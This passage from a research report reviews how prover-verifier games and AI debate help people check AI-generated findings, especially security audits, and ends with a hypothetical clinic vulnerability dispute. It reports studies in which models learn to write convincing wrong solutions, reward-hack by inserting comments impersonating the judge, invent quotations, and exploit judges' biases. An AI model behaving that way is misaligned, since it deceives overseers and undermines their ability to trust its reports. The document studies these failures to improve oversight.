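Training the prover only to get right answers made it even more accurate, but its solutions became harder to judge. It began solving each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy a model gives up to produce checkable text a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the original accuracies as about 60% for the checkable prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correctness.

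Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by using one model to solve problems and another to explain the solutions. They trained the first only to get right answers. The second, a translator, rewrites each solution for a small verifier while keeping the answer. In their tests with older, smaller models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right, the translated solutions 56.9%, and their version of the original method 22.3%. They acknowledge that the original method may have done badly partly because their prover couldn't reason before writing its solution. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

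A translated solution may describe steps that the solver never took. By Fok and Weld's argument, this would matter little for a single decision if the reader can check the steps. A security tool could similarly search for vulnerabilities in whatever way works best, then have a second model explain each finding to the reviewer.

Training such a writer would require many findings with known answers, as both maths experiments did. Developers could use planted bugs or real vulnerabilities with working proofs of concept, but they would find it harder to get code they know is safe. The maths problems, like the LSAT questions, also contain everything needed to check an answer, which security findings often don't.

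The training also produces a model that is good at writing convincing wrong solutions. In a small pilot with ten participants, people judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover's solutions to train critics. A security team could also use such a model to write false findings for testing its reviewers.

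### Do short time limits exaggerate the problem?

The evaluators in these experiments had far less time than an auditor might spend on a difficult finding. Someone reading 250 words a minute would get through only a fifth of a 5,000-token passage (roughly 3,700 words) in three minutes. The maths evaluators had 45 seconds and couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper. They were told in their instructions that they might not have time to read everything.

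Time limits could have made the increase in people's mistakes after RLHF larger, but they can't explain it by themselves, because Wen and colleagues used the same limits before and after. A reader can reject a nonsensical argument in seconds, but has to search the passage to expose a well-chosen false quotation. With an hour per question, evaluators might have caught most of the invented evidence and found the two versions of the model almost equally easy to judge.

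More time might help less with the programs. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after the training (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes. Another ten minutes of simple tests would probably have missed the same bugs. Even the contractors in the CriticGPT study, who took far longer, caught fewer planted bugs than the models did.

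Short time limits are also realistic for some security work. The developers in Lin's study of AdaTaint spent about as long on each alert as the maths evaluators had for each solution, but curl's maintainers may spend hours on one report. The experiments therefore resemble the quick sorting of alerts more than a full investigation.

The people whose ratings shape a model may spend even less time on each judgment. Wen and colleagues note that companies often use ratings from anonymous, untrained users who may spend only a minute on each one. An auditor with a whole afternoon could still receive justifications from a model that learned to convince people in a minute. Neither experiment varied the time limit, so how much of the effect would remain for that auditor is unknown.

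## Two models arguing before a human judge

When a model is trained to win human approval, a persuasive mistake can go unnoticed because the training rewards nobody for exposing it. Debate adds a second model that wins by exposing such mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* for training models on questions that people can't judge unaided. A security team could also use debate to present findings, with one model arguing that a vulnerability is real and another arguing that it isn't. Palod and colleagues had a single model write both sides, whereas debaters answer each other and each is rewarded for winning.

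### How a debate narrows a question

Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A person then decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and that model wins while the other loses.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two models debate where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They don't discuss the beaches or the weather. The debate follows only the line of argument that the models predict will decide the question, so it can be short even when a full comparison would be very long.

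A numerical example shows how far this can reduce the judge's work. Suppose a model claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. Its opponent asks how many of them are below 500. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which half. They keep halving the range, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge has to check that the counts add up and test whether that number is prime.

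Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every statement and make each new lie fit the facts the judge can see, while the opponent wins by refuting just one. In an early test, a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. The classifier's accuracy rose to 88.9% when two programs arguing for different digits took turns choosing the pixels.

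The debaters in that test could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't fake them, and Irving and colleagues say that debate only works if the evidence can't be a lie. Source code that the judge opens and tests that the judge runs meet this condition. The debugger session in the invented HTTP/3 report that curl received would not have met it.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong. An ordinary audit finding with a one-sided justification is much like this, because the reviewer gets one verdict and one argument, with no opposing model to point out what the argument omits. But researchers usually assign the consultant's answer so that it is wrong half the time, whereas an auditing model chooses its own verdict and may be right far more often. Consultancy experiments can therefore show how people respond to a one-sided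 argument, but not how often reviewers will accept a false one in real audits.

### People as judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) recounts that in the first human experiments, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's accuracy on questions about long reading passages. The 2023 study let debaters quote evidence and judges ask questions. Debate then worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The judges couldn't read the passage, so part of the benefit may have come from seeing quotations. An auditor can open any file, but can't realistically read most of the code in a large program.

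By 2025, models could debate well enough to help human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single AI consultant.

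The results for consultancy are close to a direct test of a one-sided justification. Calculated from the published counts, the rate of agreement with the consultant's position beforehand was 62% in sessions where it was right and 39% where it was wrong. After hearing the argument, people agreed in 84% and 63%. Their ability to tell right positions from wrong ones hardly changed (d′ was 0.58 before and 0.67 after), but they became more willing to agree (the threshold c fell from about zero to −0.66). The merely persuasive text in the hypothetical audit at the start of this report had almost exactly this effect. When people began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they abandoned the right answer about half the time.

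Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. They balanced each condition so that about half of the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. One group chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. A second group got a consultancy session instead of the debate, and a third read a debate but then answered a different question on the same topic.

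| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The rise in the first row was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it is less impressive than it looks. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, 53 of whom ended up right, which isn't clearly better than choosing between the two statements at random. The group also had more room to improve because it started well below chance. Final accuracy differed by about nine percentage points between debate and consultancy, with a margin of error of about 15.

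Two further groups read debates before discussing them with other people or with models. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points after the reading, although neither rise was statistically significant on its own. Among the roughly 320 people in all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is better evidence of a real but modest benefit.

Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit transfers to related questions, but the rise in the last row of the table was not significant, and the likely range for the final accuracy (49% to 67%) includes chance. Such transfer would be useful in an audit, because a reviewer who learned from one debate that a library handles input unsafely might judge the next finding about that library more accurately.

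Confidence was a better guide to accuracy than in the experiment on assertions, where programmers were as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. People who read a debate judged correctly about 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. A team could therefore ask for a second review when a debate leaves the reviewer unsure. Consultancy, by contrast, raised confidence without improving accuracy.

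### Weaker models as judges, and results on code

A team with thousands of findings may want a cheaper model to judge most of the debates. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models that they considered less capable than the debaters. Most gained little or lost accuracy. Among judges that had not been told to hold a particular belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the answers already, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be misled by it.

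Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions under which model judges do benefit from debate. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with known answers. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, a version of consultancy, had no critic. The proposer still defended an answer it had chosen itself, which makes this version even closer to an ordinary security finding.

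The table shows the results on code as macro-F1 scores, which average how well a judge identifies correct programs and how well it identifies incorrect ones. Elasky and colleagues also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Change in score with debate | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
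|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate also raised the score by 14 to 16 points for both pairs of models on the logic puzzles. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, accepting wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often while rejecting right ones about as often as before.

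Pairs succeeded when the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two pairs, the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said, which resembles automation bias in people. With only five pairs, this explanation for why some succeeded is still a hypothesis.

Later rounds of debate added almost nothing. Judges who saw only the critic's first statement scored as well as those who saw the rebuttals, and they reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. A reviewer who already has a finding and its justification may therefore get most of the benefit of debate from one good critique, although nobody has run this comparison with security auditors.

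### Arguments too tangled to check

A debate can only settle a question if the debaters can find the flaw in the wrong side's argument. Suppose a model argues that a file parser is safe, using forty technical claims, one of which is false. Its opponent has good reason to think the parser is vulnerable but would need months to work out which claim is false. If the rules require the opponent to name that claim, the first model wins even though it is wrong.

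A debater defending a wrong answer can make an argument whose flaw the opponent can't find, and the debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arose unplanned in Beth Barnes's 2020 experiments, in which people debated physics questions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply with a different set of rules. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick one probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. These rules move the burden of finding a specific mistake to the prover. If neither model can find the flaw in the forty claims, the estimator can give many of them low probabilities,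 the prover can't show that any particular one is too low, and the argument fails.

The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. However, the method also rejects some correct arguments, those whose conclusions are sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. For example, an argument might hold only if twenty independent claims are all true. If each claim is 99% certain, the conclusion is 82% certain, but if each is 95% certain, the conclusion is only 36% certain. A judge who can't tell 99% from 95% learns very little from such an argument. An honest prover therefore needs what the paper calls a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly.

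For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest overlapping tests, which together make it likely that a program works even if the estimator is uncertain about each test. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, and its main theorem contained an error that some of its authors later found and corrected. The corrected theorem is still about idealised debaters and doesn't show that a person could follow such a debate.

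A debate may also be too long to read, even if each step is simple. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) proves that any problem a debate of reasonable length can settle can also be settled by a debate in which the judge inspects only about log n bits of the transcript, where n is the size of the problem. Doubling the size of the problem then adds only a small, fixed amount of reading. The proof also assumes ideal debaters. And although a single bit is meaningful in a mathematical proof, a security reviewer may need to understand several files to make sense of one disputed line.

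### Debaters that exploit the judge's errors

Even a short, clear debate can lead to the wrong verdict if the judge makes predictable mistakes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had a model rewrite one side's arguments to use a rhetorical tactic: extra length, needless jargon, a logical fallacy, or repeated use of the reader's first impression. Half of the rewritten arguments accused the real culprit, and half accused an innocent suspect.

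The tactics shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a likely range of 2.9 to 14.2. The study was too small to confirm an effect for any one tactic. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary bad writing may have less influence. Speaking order mattered more than the tactics. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A security tool that always showed the argument for a vulnerability first could therefore bias its reviewers, whatever the arguments contained.

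Liu's debaters used these tactics because the researchers told them to. Kenton's team at Google DeepMind tested whether models learn to exploit a judge during training. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve hard maths problems, with rewards set by a weaker model, Flash Lite, acting as judge. Without an opponent, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge.

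Adding a critic to the same training raised the solver's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy then stayed near the peak instead of declining. Training on the known right answers reached 77.3%. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the later decline is more important because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also exploited weaknesses in the judge. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of 50 to 150 words, which also leave a critic less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solver's text, and the judge often accepted them. Instructions to be honest had little effect. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because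 it was rewarded for winning. In triage, such a critic would object to real vulnerabilities as readily as to false ones.

Using several different judges might help, because a tactic that works on one may fail on another. In a theoretical paper cited by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues found some support for this. When they combined people's separate verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further. But voting can't correct an error that most of the judges share, and many people may well be swayed by length or jargon.

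Judges can also look for claims they can test. In Liu's experiment, people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who did not. Better readers may have been more likely to notice the physical evidence, so this doesn't prove that telling people to look for it would help. Liu and colleagues suggest testing that.

### One disputed vulnerability

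A hypothetical audit of a clinic's booking website shows what a debate might add to triage. One model, the accuser, reports that a function called `export_record` sends a patient's file to anyone who supplies the patient's number, because it never checks who is asking. Another model, the defender, argues that this is not a vulnerability.

The defender admits that the check is missing but says the clinic's web server blocks outside requests for that function. The accuser replies that doctors' tablets connect through port 8443, which bypasses the web server. The defender answers that the firewall accepts connections to that port only from inside the clinic. The accuser says the firewall rule covers the clinic's old network address and no longer applies.

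By now the two models agree about the code but disagree about whether someone outside the clinic can reach port 8443, so the judge should test that claim. With the clinic's permission, the judge creates a record for a fictitious patient and requests it through that port from a laptop on an outside network. The vulnerability is real if the record arrives, but if the connection fails, the accuser's route doesn't work.

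Either model's argument alone could have misled a careful reviewer, even though both models' first statements were true. A reviewer could have confirmed the accuser's statement in a minute and accepted the finding without knowing about the web server. A reviewer who confirmed the defender's statement might have closed the case without knowing about port 8443. Each model had a reason to mention the fact that the other left out.

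If the connection fails, the debate also provides some evidence that the code is safe, whereas a failed proof of concept provides very little. An ideal accuser would have chosen the best available attack, so that attack's failure would suggest that none exists. But a real accuser may have missed one, and if both debaters are copies of the same model, the defender has probably missed it too. The team can estimate how strong this evidence is by planting vulnerabilities in similar code and counting how many the accuser finds.

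The accuser could still argue that any employee on the clinic's network can read every patient's file. The defender might reply that staff need this access in emergencies. As with curl's busy loop, the answer depends on what the people affected are willing to tolerate, so the judge would have to ask the clinic and couldn't settle it by sending a request from a laptop.
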